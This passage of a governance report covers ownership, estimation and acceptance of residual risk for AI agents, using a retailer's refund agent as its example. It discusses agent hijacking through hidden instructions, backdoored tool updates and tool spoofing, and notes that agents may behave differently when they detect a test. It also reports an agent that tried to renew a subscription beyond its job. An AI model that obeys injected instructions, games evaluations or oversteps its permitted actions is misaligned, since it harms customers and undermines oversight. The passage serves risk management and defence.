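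PwC Singapore and NIST treat security specialists as advisers, but Maryland gives them the final decision on MCP servers. A server that can send, change or delete anything must use OAuth, a standard that lets software connect with limited, revocable permissions. If such a server accepts only a static key, which works for anyone who obtains it, the security office must refuse it "regardless of business need".

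Under this rule, the retailer could not use the email company's MCP server if the server accepted only a static key, no matter how many customers were waiting for a reply. Such refusals could be common. Bhatt cites an analysis of 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth.

Clinton warns that when security teams refuse outright, employees connect agents anyway, leaving the company with no monitoring and usually no way to switch them off. Clinton thinks security staff should make the risks clear and limit them, but leave acceptance to people with the authority for it. Clinton works for a company that sells agents, and bases this on experience without giving figures. Still, the weakness in a strict veto is real. Maryland, for example, prohibits unapproved servers and expects managers to report them, but managers can only report the ones they know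 about.

Advice has the opposite weakness, since a business owner with a launch date can ignore it. A business owner may also lack the authority to accept the risk. If a stolen key would let an attacker send convincing emails in the retailer's name, every department that writes to customers is exposed, and the head of customer service can't accept that risk for them.

The most defensible arrangement lets the security owner set the minimum protections and block any connection that lacks them. Any exception must go above the business owner to the accepting official. Beyond that minimum, the security owner only advises. They shouldn't decide, for example, how many undeserved refunds are worth paying to keep customers happy, because they have no special insight into that question.

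### The split applied to the refund agent

For the refund agent's three tools, the owners' responsibilities might look like this:

| Tool | Business owner | Technical owner | Security owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Which customer details a refund decision needs | Read-only access and a limit on how many orders the agent can look up | How an outsider could extract other people's orders |
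| Refund payments | The £200 cap and the monthly loss the retailer will tolerate | Enforcing the cap and a daily total in the payment function | How fraudsters could exploit the agent, and what should raise an alarm |
| Email through another company's MCP server | What the agent may write, and to whom | Keeping the server on a tested version | Vetting the supplier and the type of credential |

Two of these boundaries need an explicit agreement. A customer who falsely claims that a kettle never arrived is committing fraud by exploiting the returns policy, not the software, so either the business or the security owner could assume that the other is watching for it. Updates to the email server involve both the engineers who install them and the security team that vetted the supplier, so a malicious update like the Postmark impostor's could get through if each team relied on the other to check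 it.

Separating the owners would also expose a dispute about the email tool. The security owner wants the tool to send email only to the address on the order, to prevent leaks. The head of customer service objects because the person returning a gift usually isn't the person who bought it, so the confirmation would go to the buyer, who would learn that the gift was unwelcome.

If one request in twenty concerns a gift, this would happen 1,000 times a month. The engineering manager could let recipients supply their own address, but the agent could then write to an address a stranger provided, which the security owner wanted to prevent. Alternatively, the agent could pass gift returns to staff, which would take them about 83 hours a month at five minutes per return.

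If the head of customer service owned the agent alone, they would probably drop the restriction after the first few complaints, whereas the head of security would probably keep it and the buyers would keep getting the emails. With three owners, the accepting official chooses explicitly between paying for 83 hours of staff time and accepting some chance of a leak. The staff time is easy to price, but somebody still has to estimate the chance of a leak.

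## What residual risk is and how to estimate it for an agent

Someone has to estimate a residual risk before anyone can accept it, but organisations differ on which controls to count and how to combine several risks into one figure. An agent's residual risk also includes ordinary errors, which a company can measure fairly well, and rare attacks, which it mostly can't.

### Three definitions

Singapore's IMDA has the simplest definition of residual risk, which is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its mitigation measures. Inherent risk is the risk before those measures, but people disagree about what counts as "before". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* defines inherent risk as the risk before any new controls, but with "existing baseline or standard controls" already in place. Residual risk is then what remains after the new controls are applied.

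Suppose the refund agent would wrongly pay 100 of its 20,000 monthly requests (0.5%) if nothing checked its decisions. The retailer already runs a history check that compares every refund claim with the customer's past orders. The check misses 10% of undeserved refunds, so 10 get through each month. The inherent risk is 100 wrong payments a month if the retailer assumes no controls, but 10 if it uses the Australian method, which includes the history check in the baseline.

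It is reasonable to start from a baseline that includes the checks all refunds go through, since nobody plans to run the agent without them. But a low starting figure can end the assessment early. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance, officials who rate every inherent risk as low can recommend skipping the full assessment, and the approving officer can accept the risks then. The retailer might rate the risk as low with ten wrong payments but not with a hundred. Nobody would then ask whether a check designed for clerks' decisions works as well on an agent's, and the owner would sign for ten wrong payments that another control might have prevented.

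The baseline for rating risk has changed even within the Australian government. In its *Threshold assessment*, part of a 2024 pilot, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) told officials to rate risks after allowing for controls that were "planned or in place". The current tool excludes new controls from the initial rating. The DTA says agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing the uses of AI that the policy covers.

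Under the Western Australian Government's AI assurance framework, a project goes to an advisory board if its residual risk is "mid-range or higher". A project team could avoid the board by being too optimistic about its new controls, whereas a federal team could avoid the full assessment by counting too much as baseline.

The US AI Risk Management Framework defines residual risk in two ways. One chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), uses ISO's definition, "risk remaining after risk treatment", which matches Singapore's. Another, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks" to the organisations that acquire an AI system and the people who use it. The second definition includes the risk that the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, even though the refusal would save the retailer money. NIST is revising the framework.

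### Ordinary errors

The retailer adds a policy check, in which another language model rereads each case against the returns policy before any refund is paid. This check also misses 10% of undeserved refunds. If its misses are independent of the history check's, it catches nine of the ten wrong payments that the history check lets through each month, leaving one. If both checks miss the same cases, all ten remain.

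The estimated number of errors that get past both checks is the number of requests times the agent's error rate, times the share of errors that the history check misses, times the share of those that the policy check also misses. If the checks are independent, this is 20,000 × 0.5% × 10% × 10% = 1. The last share is a conditional probability, so it can't be taken from the policy check's overall miss rate unless the checks are independent.

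The retailer could measure it by making up 1,000 undeserved requests and running them through the history check. About 100 would pass, and the retailer would then run those through the policy check. If the policy check missed 40 of them, four wrong payments a month would remain.

Checks often miss the same cases because they use the same information or the same model. If the order database wrongly lists a kettle as lost in the post, both checks will approve the refund. If the policy check uses the same language model as the agent, it may misread an ambiguous policy in the same way. Adding a human reviewer doesn't fully solve this. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable. A clerk who sees that a refund has passed two checks may barely look at it.

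An attack can also defeat several controls at once, as in the procurement example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, where payment approvals and audit logs both relied on the agent's identity.

The 0.5% error rate is uncertain too. If staff review 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and find five wrong payments, 0.5% is the best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The 100 wrong payments a month could then be between about 30 and 230. Staff can narrow this range by reviewing more decisions, which is practical because ordinary errors are fairly common.

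An error rate also needs something to compare it with. NIST notes that assessing an AI system that replaces human work requires a human baseline, which is hard to establish because AI systems do tasks differently from people. If the retailer's clerks used to wrongly pay 1% of requests, the agent would be an improvement even without the policy check.

New controls can also do harm. If the policy check wrongly held up 2% of the other requests, about 400 customers a month would have to wait. An estimate of the retailer's losses would not include these delays.

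### A rare, severe case

Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent and makes it send fifty £200 payments an hour. Over eight hours, perhaps overnight when nobody is watching, it would send 400 payments and cost the retailer £80,000. The agent handles about 28 requests an hour on average, so an alarm set high enough to allow for busy afternoons might not go off at fifty an hour.

This loss depends on the agent's permissions and on how long people take to respond, so the retailer can calculate it without knowing anything about attackers. If they stopped the agent within an hour, the loss would be £10,000. A limit of £40,000 a day on all refunds would at least halve the loss from an attack that falls within a single day, though it might block genuine refunds in a busy week.

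The likelihood is much harder to estimate. A hijacking costs an average of £8,000 a year if it happens once in ten years, and £80,000 a year if it happens every year. The retailer has no data to show which is closer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deals with this kind of uncertainty by having estimators give the lowest and highest plausible success rates for a step in an attack, and then their confidence that the true rate lies in that range.

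The figure an owner signs for depends on how the retailer combines the two risks. The table shows average yearly losses if every wrong payment costs the full £200 and a hijacking happens once in ten years.

| | The two checks' misses are independent | The two checks miss the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | £2,400 | £24,000 |
| Hijacking | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Largest single risk | £8,000 | £24,000 |
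| Sum of both risks | £10,400 | £32,000 |

The Digital Transformation Agency uses the highest single rating as the overall inherent rating. This prevents an average from hiding a severe risk, but a project with one medium risk gets the same overall rating as a project with eight. Adding the risks up, as in one of NIST's definitions, would distinguish the two projects but requires a common unit, and it's hard to put a price on a customer's leaked address. By "unmitigated" risks, NIST presumably means whatever is left of each risk, because a literal reading would make the refund agent's total zero when the checks and the £200 cap only partly mitigate both risks.

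### What a clean test can support

The retailer could pay testers to try to hijack the agent. Suppose they make 300 attempts and all fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. After *n* attempts with no success, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the number of attempts without a success needed for a 1% rate.

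A 1% bound applies to each attempt, and attackers can keep trying. If 1% of attempts succeed and attackers make 100 a month, there's a 63% chance that at least one works in any given month. To get the monthly chance down to 1%, the success rate would have to be about one in 10,000, and the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a single success to show that. The agent may well be that safe already, but 300 attempts are too few to show it.

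Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for the refund agent, because testers who counted only wrongful refunds would miss an attempt that got the agent to email them a stranger's address.

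The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. Rewording the same trick 300 times is little more than one test. If the testers type all 300 attempts as complaints, they learn nothing about whether an attacker could hide instructions in a photo of a broken kettle.

Kaur argues that how well a test separates safe systems from unsafe ones matters more than the number of attempts. In an illustrative calculation, a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. Skilled testers are therefore worth paying for, provided the company knows how often they succeed against each kind of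 system. It could find out by having them attack both a deliberately weakened copy of the agent and a well-protected one.

Another approach is to extrapolate from test results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful response. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. This helps when the danger comes from volume, as with 20,000 requests a month, but much less when it comes from a kind of attack missing from the test.

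Rare behaviour is also hard to find. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for efficiently generating realistic examples of an unwanted behaviour from a given model. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples responses from the model, keeps those that show the behaviour and trains on them. If the behaviour occurs once in a million responses, this baseline must sample about a million responses for each example it finds.

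### Why agents strain these estimates

Real attackers learn from their failures. *SIRAJ* (2025), a method for testing agents, tests for this by having an attacking model rewrite each harmful test case that the agent refuses, up to three times. The score is the share of refused cases in which the agent eventually does something unsafe. A company that only counted first attempts would record all of those refusals as evidence of safety. The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't apply to these attempts, because each one builds on the last.

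Agents also change after testing, and a clean test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. Clinton's incident-response agent at Anthropic started behaving differently when only its model changed. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to revalidate an assessment after a material change in how they use or operate the AI. That rule works only if someone notices the change, and users of the Postmark impostor didn't notice the update that added its backdoor.

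Errors can build up over the steps of an agent's task. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, about one task in ten goes wrong. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps use it to order too much or too little stock.

When several agents work together, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially, so testing each agent separately can't predict what they will do as a group. In another of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both could pass their own tests, but the first would still promise customers refunds that the second blocks.

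Agents that different people approved can also fail together. Suppose five of the retailer's agents could each cost it £80,000, and all five depend on the same tool. If an attacker compromises that tool, the retailer could lose £400,000 in one night, although no owner signed for more than £80,000.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Kaur points out that if a model infers it is being tested and follows one cautious strategy throughout, all the results depend on that strategy, so even many more trials would add limited evidence. The 300 clean attempts would then mostly show how the agent behaves when it detects a test.

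The retailer can partly address this by collecting evidence from real use. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them continuously. The refund agent could start with 1,000 real requests a month, with staff checking every payment before it goes out. This would give a good estimate of ordinary errors, but a trial with no hijackings would be weak evidence that the risk of hijacking is low, since attackers may not have tried yet.

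### Whether "medium" is enough to sign for

Many organisations express risk as a word from a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, "medium" covers both a harm that is almost certain but insignificant and one that is rare but severe. The refund agent's frequent small wrong payments and its £80,000 hijacking could therefore both be "medium", though the retailer would budget for the wrong payments and put someone on call at night for the hijacking. A person who signs for a "medium" risk can't tell which kind they have accepted.

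The same risk can also get different ratings under different matrices. In the Queensland Government's *ICT Risk matrix*, a rare event with the worst consequence is "high" and goes to senior managers for review every quarter. Under the federal matrix, it would be "medium".

The descriptions that define each rating are often as vague as the rating words themselves. In the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance, a privacy breach is "minor" if it exposes limited sensitive data about a small group, and "moderate" if it involves "moderate amounts of sensitive data". Two officials could easily disagree about how to rate a leak of 5,000 customers' orders. The guidance tells them to choose the higher inherent rating when in doubt, which makes the ratings more cautious but leaves the definitions vague.

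New South Wales has tried to reduce the disagreement by replacing "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a process that automatically determines how much oversight a project needs, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Two officials assessing the same project should now agree more often, but their shared assessment could still be wrong.

Defenders of ratings usually argue that false precision is worse. NIST notes that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed. A figure of £8,000 a year for hijacking is a calculated loss multiplied by a guess about frequency. Because it looks like a measurement, the accepting official may trust it more than a rating of "medium", despite having less reason to.

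This defence is weak for ordinary errors, because the retailer can count them, and calling them "medium" would discard those counts. For rare attacks, it's a good reason to avoid a single figure but a poor reason to use a word with no numbers attached. RMIT University's *Risk rating tools guides and methodology* defines each word with numbers. For example, "almost certain" means a chance above 90% and an event that the university expects within six months. People can later check such a rating against what happened. The retailer could similarly state a range, such as between once a year and once in fifty years, and add that it rests on the head of security's judgement.

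The retailer should also state the size of the loss separately from its likelihood, because it knows the size much better. The accepting official may be unable to predict whether or when a hijacking will happen, but can still decide whether the retailer could afford to lose £80,000 in a night. If it couldn't, the engineers can lower the daily limit without waiting for a better forecast.

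## Who may accept a residual risk

Once the retailer has estimated what the refund agent could still do wrong, someone has to decide whether to run it anyway. Risk acceptance is a decision to operate with a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to make it. If engineers switch the agent on and nobody asks what could go wrong, the company carries the risk, but nobody has accepted it. The same is true if a junior developer signs for a risk without that authority.

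### What counts as acceptance

NIST's Risk Management Framework separates accepting a risk from postponing a fix, which people often confuse. Weaknesses that the organisation intends to repair go into a plan with tasks, resources and completion dates, while those that the accepting official accepts as residual risk need no entry. If the retailer's engineers promise a daily limit on refunds by March, a hijacking could still cost £80,000 overnight before then, so someone has to accept that risk until the limit is in place.

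An exception to policy gives permission to break a rule, whereas acceptance concerns the harm that might follow. If the security team lets the email tool use a static key for a month, someone must still decide whether the retailer could cope with a thief sending convincing emails in its name. Some organisations handle both decisions through one process. At CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the chief information officer approves residual risks through policy waivers. That can work if the waiver describes the possible harm as well as the rule.

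Insurance transfers some of the cost of a risk but can't undo harm such as the leak of an address, so someone still has to accept the risk that remains. If the retailer's policy covers fraud losses above the first £10,000, the retailer pays the first £10,000 of each loss, plus anything the insurer excludes.

### The US federal authorisation step

US federal agencies must decide who can accept a risk before a system starts operating. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of NIST's control on authorisation, requires each agency to assign every system a senior official who can accept its risks. This official either oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. They must be a federal employee, so an agency can't leave the decision to a contractor.

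NIST divides the authorisation step into five tasks:

1. The system owner assembles a package with the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, the plan of repairs and a summary.
2. The accepting official works out how large the risk is, with help from senior security and privacy officials.
3. The official chooses a response. If the response is to reduce the risk, assessors test the controls again afterwards.
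4. The official consults whoever oversees risk across the organisation, then decides whether the risk is acceptable and grants or denies authorisation.
5. The official reports the decision and any serious weaknesses, so that senior managers can see them alongside the organisation's other risks.

The official's representative can do the second, third and fifth tasks, but only the official can make the decision in the fourth. NIST writes that explicit acceptance "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization". If it could be, an official who was uneasy about a system could pass the decision to a deputy who would find it harder to refuse.

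The drawback of the rule is that one official has to make many decisions. At CMS, the chief information officer must sign for every system in production. Several specialists and the chief information security officer review each package first, so the chief information officer presumably relies heavily on their summaries. NIST also lets system owners judge some of the assessors' findings inconsequential. Those findings stay in the reports, which the accepting official is responsible for understanding, but a busy official may never look at them again.

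The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) tells US federal agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept AI risks at the "lowest appropriate level". This is compatible with NIST's instruction that a senior official authorise a whole information system, because the memo applies only to the AI functions within the system. A less senior official could therefore accept the risk of one use of AI, while the system it runs on still needs the senior official's authorisation. However, an official who is too junior may be unable to refuse a use of AI that their boss wants.

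The official can also authorise a system with conditions. NIST's examples include limiting the number of users, restricting the hours of use and adding more logging. The retailer's accepting official could allow the refund agent to handle up to 1,000 requests a month, during office hours only, with refunds capped at £50. NIST's procedure requires the system owner to acknowledge the conditions and the official to keep checking that the owner follows them. A breach is grounds for withdrawing the authorisation.

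If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the official denies authorisation. A new system then stays off, and a running system has to stop. An official who knows that the retailer has no staff to process refunds by hand will find it very hard to refuse, so the retailer needs a manual fallback before the official considers the case.

When an organization uses a system that belongs to someone else, NIST has one of the organization's own officials sign a separate "authorization to use". The provider has accepted the risk of running the service, but the organization still has to accept the risk of putting its own information into it. The same reasoning applies to the refund agent's email tool. The email company may be comfortable with the security of its MCP server, but that doesn't commit the retailer to trusting the server with its customers' addresses.

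When a system puts more than one department or organisation at risk, CA-6 offers joint authorisation, either by several officials from the same organisation or with at least one from outside it. This would suit a payment function that five of the retailer's agents share, since one director shouldn't accept a risk for four other departments. But each signatory may assume that the others read the package carefully. The retailer should agree in advance that a single refusal keeps the system off, and decide which signatory must explain the decision if it goes wrong.

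Australia's federal government allows more delegation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) requires each use of AI to have a designated accountable owner, who can have other people carry out the required actions. High-risk uses also need oversight from a governance body. At the Department of Finance, for example, a co-chaired committee of senior executives oversees key decisions about AI.

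Australia brings in more people as the risk grows, while the US procedure normally relies on one person. A committee probably knows more about a difficult case than any single official, but one of its chairs should sign personally so that the members can't blame each other.

### More senior signatures for graver risks

A company with hundreds of agents can't send every risk to its chief executive. The US military has a similar problem. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by combining its severity with its probability, and Defense Department policy sets how senior an official must be to accept a risk at each rating. The last column of this table shows one way the retailer could copy the arrangement.

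| Risk level | Who accepts it in the US military | Possible equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | The program manager | Head of customer service |
| Serious | A program executive officer, who oversees several programs | Operations director |
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a service such as the Army | Chief executive |

The official has to accept the risk before the military exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also formally agree. An acceptance covers a particular configuration and way of operating the system, so the same hazard may need a second acceptance if a later test raises its risk.

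Under the standard, a hazard that could kill someone rates as at least a medium risk, however improbable it is, unless engineers eliminate it. A program manager can accept a medium risk, so the decision to accept a small chance of a death doesn't necessarily go to the most senior officials.

Such a ladder keeps minor decisions quick and major ones visible, but it gives people a reason to underrate risks. If a "serious" rating means waiting a month for the operations director, the head of customer service will be tempted to call the risk "medium". Someone who doesn't need the approval should set the rating, as Maryland's security office does for MCP servers.

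A ladder can also miss risks that add up, such as those of the five agents that depend on one tool. If the chief executive signs only for possible losses above £100,000, none of the five £80,000 risks would reach the chief executive. To catch them, the retailer would have to apply the threshold to the combined possible loss from everything that depends on the tool.

The international standards are much less specific about seniority. ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, requires risk owners to approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risks. ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent for managing AI, requires approval from managers the organisation has designated for the purpose, who need not be the risk owners.

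Neither standard sets a maximum acceptable risk. Two retailers could hold the same certificate even if one let its head of customer service accept an £80,000 loss and the other required board approval. Asking who signed the acceptance would help a customer judge how seriously a supplier takes these decisions.

### Limits on what anyone may accept

Some organisations set a limit above which nobody may accept a residual risk. Australia's Department of Finance writes in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* that it won't approve any use of AI whose risk is still medium or high after safeguards. If the residual risk is uncertain or poorly understood, the department defers deployment until it can reduce the risk appropriately.

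This rule protects officials from pressure to sign, but its effect depends on what "medium" means. The Australian government's matrix can rate frequent but trivial harms as medium, so the refund agent could fail because of small mistakes that the retailer could easily afford. The rule on uncertainty would be even harder to satisfy because of the risk of hijacking.

The Department of Finance can be strict because it mostly uses AI for tasks such as drafting, summarising and analysis, and doesn't use it for administrative decisions. Under the same rule, a company whose agents pay out money would probably have to abandon many of them or start rating medium risks as low.

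US federal agencies may not accept the risk of using "high-impact" AI without the safeguards OMB requires. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators, among other practices. A reviewer who wasn't involved in development must comment on the impact assessment, and those comments go to the person who signs for the risk. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using it.

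An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after a written finding that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The chief AI officer can't delegate this power. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its justification, as far as law and policy allow. The US National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

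OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still tells agencies to report against these rules. Agencies can therefore let fairly junior officials accept the risk of an AI use, while only senior officials can give permission to skip a safeguard. This seems sensible, because a junior official's judgement is safer when the minimum protections are already in place.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, contacted 28 of them. Its article *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that some had met the requirements, others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

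FedScoop also found four high-impact uses that had avoided the requirements because officials had retired them or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage. The rules are meant to stop systems that don't comply, so this may be a success. But relabeling a system is also an easy way to meet a deadline. Small, temporary pilot projects are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

*Article 9* of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". A provider therefore can't justify a system just by approving its hazards one at a time.

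The provider must also first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. It therefore can't just warn customers about a fault it could fix. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, which makes it harder to declare whatever result it gets acceptable.

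Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who judges the risk or how much risk is acceptable. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If a customer connects a well-designed agent to a database full of errors, some of the resulting risk may fall outside the rule. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the Act needs further guidance to keep its safeguards effective as the technology changes.

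The rule doesn't apply yet. The high-risk obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. A retailer's refund agent is probably not on the high-risk list, so Article 9 may never cover it.

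### Risks that fall on customers

The retailer may risk its own money, but a leak would expose its customers' addresses, and a wrongful refusal would deny them refunds they are owed. The moral objection is that nobody at the retailer can accept those risks, because accepting a risk means consenting to it, and people can consent only to their own risks. A director who signs for a possible leak is agreeing to harm that would fall mostly on customers.

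The same difficulty arises in US federal guidance. Under CA-6, the official accepts risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. A public official can at least claim to act for the public, whereas a director at the retailer answers to its owners. CMS describes acceptance as the response for when reducing a risk would cost more than its potential impact. That comparison is fair when the same party bears both the expense and the harm. If the retailer would pay for the control but its customers would suffer the leak, the retailer could save money by undercounting their losses.

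Taken literally, the objection would prevent any shop from opening, because a company would need the consent of everyone it might harm. Human clerks also leak addresses and wrongly refuse refunds, and every delivery van puts pedestrians at risk. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that a company owes people a justification for exposing them to a risk, and that its own official's signature doesn't provide one.

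One possible justification is disclosure. If the retailer tells customers before they buy that an agent handles refunds and what could go wrong, those who dislike the idea can shop elsewhere. A customer whose kettle has already broken can get a refund only from that retailer, so telling them about the agent then gives them no real choice unless they can ask for a human. OMB asks agencies to let people opt in and out of AI pilots where possible, which is closer to consent than a notice is. The information that Article 9 requires goes to the organisation using the AI, so it may never reach the people the AI affects.

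Another justification is that the people exposed to the risk also benefit. Customers who get their refunds in minutes might reasonably prefer the agent, even if it makes occasional mistakes. But some people bear the risk without benefiting. Suppose the order database covers two million customers. The agent handles at most 240,000 requests a year, so at least 88% of those customers are exposed to a leak without getting a refund that year. The retailer could largely fix this by letting the agent read only orders with an open refund request, so that most of the people exposed to a leak through the agent would be people it was serving.

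The retailer can also reply that society has already decided which risks a business may impose, through consumer and data protection laws whose limits the company didn't choose. This is the best reply where the law is clear. For example, if an agent systematically refuses refunds that customers are legally owed, no director can accept that as a residual risk, because the company has no right to keep the money. The reply is weaker where laws are late or missing, as with the EU's delayed rules for high-risk AI.

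People exposed to a risk can also have a say in the decision or a remedy afterwards. The US military's user representative has a say before anyone accepts a serious risk, but represents the system's users, not bystanders. OMB requires agencies to offer people harmed by decisions made with high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The retailer could do the same for customers refused refunds at little cost. An appeal can't undo a leak, so for that risk the retailer has to rely on limiting what the agent can reach.

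## What a signed acceptance should record and when it lapses

An acceptance record is a signed document that states what risk the organisation accepted, who accepted it, on what evidence, under what conditions and until when. It should settle in advance any argument about what was approved. Suppose the operations director signs a page accepting the risks of "the refund agent", and a month later the engineers give the agent a fourth tool. If that tool causes a loss, the director can say that nobody mentioned it, and the engineers can say that the director approved the agent.

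US federal agencies split this content between two documents. The authorisation package holds the evidence about a system. The decision the official sends back is much shorter and, under NIST's framework, contains the verdict, its terms and conditions, an expiry date or a review frequency, and any events that should prompt a review.

Australian agencies put most of what a signed acceptance should record into an impact assessment. In its final part, the Digital Transformation Agency's *12. Use case review and next steps*, officials list each medium or high risk, summarise the controls, explain how they changed the rating and choose an overall residual rating.

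Neither government designed its form for agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) offers a template that covers agents' permissions, spending limits and MCP servers. It asks companies to complete the template before deployment and again whenever an agent's authority changes, and to back every row with evidence. The template comes with no results from companies that have used it.

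### What the official accepts

The record should first identify the exact agent, including the versions of its model and its written instructions. A new model alone changed how Clinton's incident-response agent behaved, so a record that named only the agent would have covered two rather different systems. The Digital Transformation Agency has officials state the type of AI and suggests that buyers ask how a supplier handles model versions. CMS comes closer to recording exact versions, because a system's owner must update its profile with every production release. If a supplier can update a model without renaming it, the record should also include the date the company tested the model.

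The next field lists every tool with its version, permissions and the company that runs it. Darapaneni and colleagues include each agent's permissions and the MCP servers it may use. The NSA recommends an inventory of agents and tools with their versions, patch history and known security problems.

A tool's name is not enough to identify it. The NSA describes attackers who got software that looks up tools by name to load their own code in place of a similarly named tool. To prevent this confusion, a record can include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The retailer can hash the software it runs itself, but for the email company's server it can hash only the tool descriptions, because the code stays on the supplier's computers.

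Australian officials must also state the problem they want to solve and the AI's purpose. It is sensible to list forbidden uses too, because an agent's permissions can allow actions outside its job. OpenAI's invoice-processing agent may have had permission to pay for the subscription it tried to renew, but entering into contracts wasn't its job. The refund agent's record could forbid it to offer compensation on top of a refund, even though its payment tool would let it.

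### What could go wrong

The record should name each harm and the people who would bear it. Australian officials work through a list of harms that includes barriers to public services and damage to the government's reputation, and they map the people whom the AI could affect directly or indirectly. Recording both the harms and the people affected shows the accepting official which losses would fall on the company and which on its customers. The signature covers only the harms in the record, so nobody has accepted a harm that was left out.

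The signed acceptance should record evidence beside each control. NIST asks assessors to report whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. The £200 cap could pass the first two tests and fail the third, because it doesn't stop smaller undeserved refunds. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests setting "specific, objective and verifiable" criteria for when a harm is under control.

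The acceptance should record the residual-risk estimate and its uncertainty. Australian officials must choose a residual rating, and their guidance asks them to be clear about the assumptions and uncertainties behind their inherent-risk ratings. Darapaneni and colleagues instead multiply the probability of failure by the exposure, the agent's authority and how far a failure could spread. They present this as a conceptual model with no data behind it. The resulting score has no obvious unit, and the four factors would help an official more than the score itself.

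### What the official turned down

The Digital Transformation Agency asks for alternatives that don't use AI, because they may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. A company should also record any controls it considered and rejected, with the reason. If hijackers later steal £80,000, the record will show whether the official rejected a daily limit or had never heard of one. The next official can also use the record to see which decisions to reopen if a control becomes cheaper.

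Dissent should have its own field, although neither government requires one. Under Australian guidance, assessors who disagree about an inherent risk must choose the higher rating, so a later reader can't tell from the rating that anyone disagreed. The same guidance recommends recording which experts the assessor consulted, what they recommended and what changed as a result, so a diligent assessor's record would at least contain traces of a warning that the agency ignored.

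An older Australian form was better because it made objecting as easy as agreeing. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Internal review and next steps*, part of a pilot version that the agency has since replaced, a legal adviser completed the statement "I am/am not satisfied" that the use met legal requirements by deleting the option that did not apply, then added a name, position and date.

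A company could give each of the three owners the same choice. Some might then object to everything, since nobody can blame them for a risk they opposed. To discourage this, the company could require anyone who objects to write down what change would satisfy them.

### Who answers for the decision

Conditions are useful only if somebody can check them. An auditor can test "handle no more than 20,000 requests a month" but not "monitor the agent appropriately".

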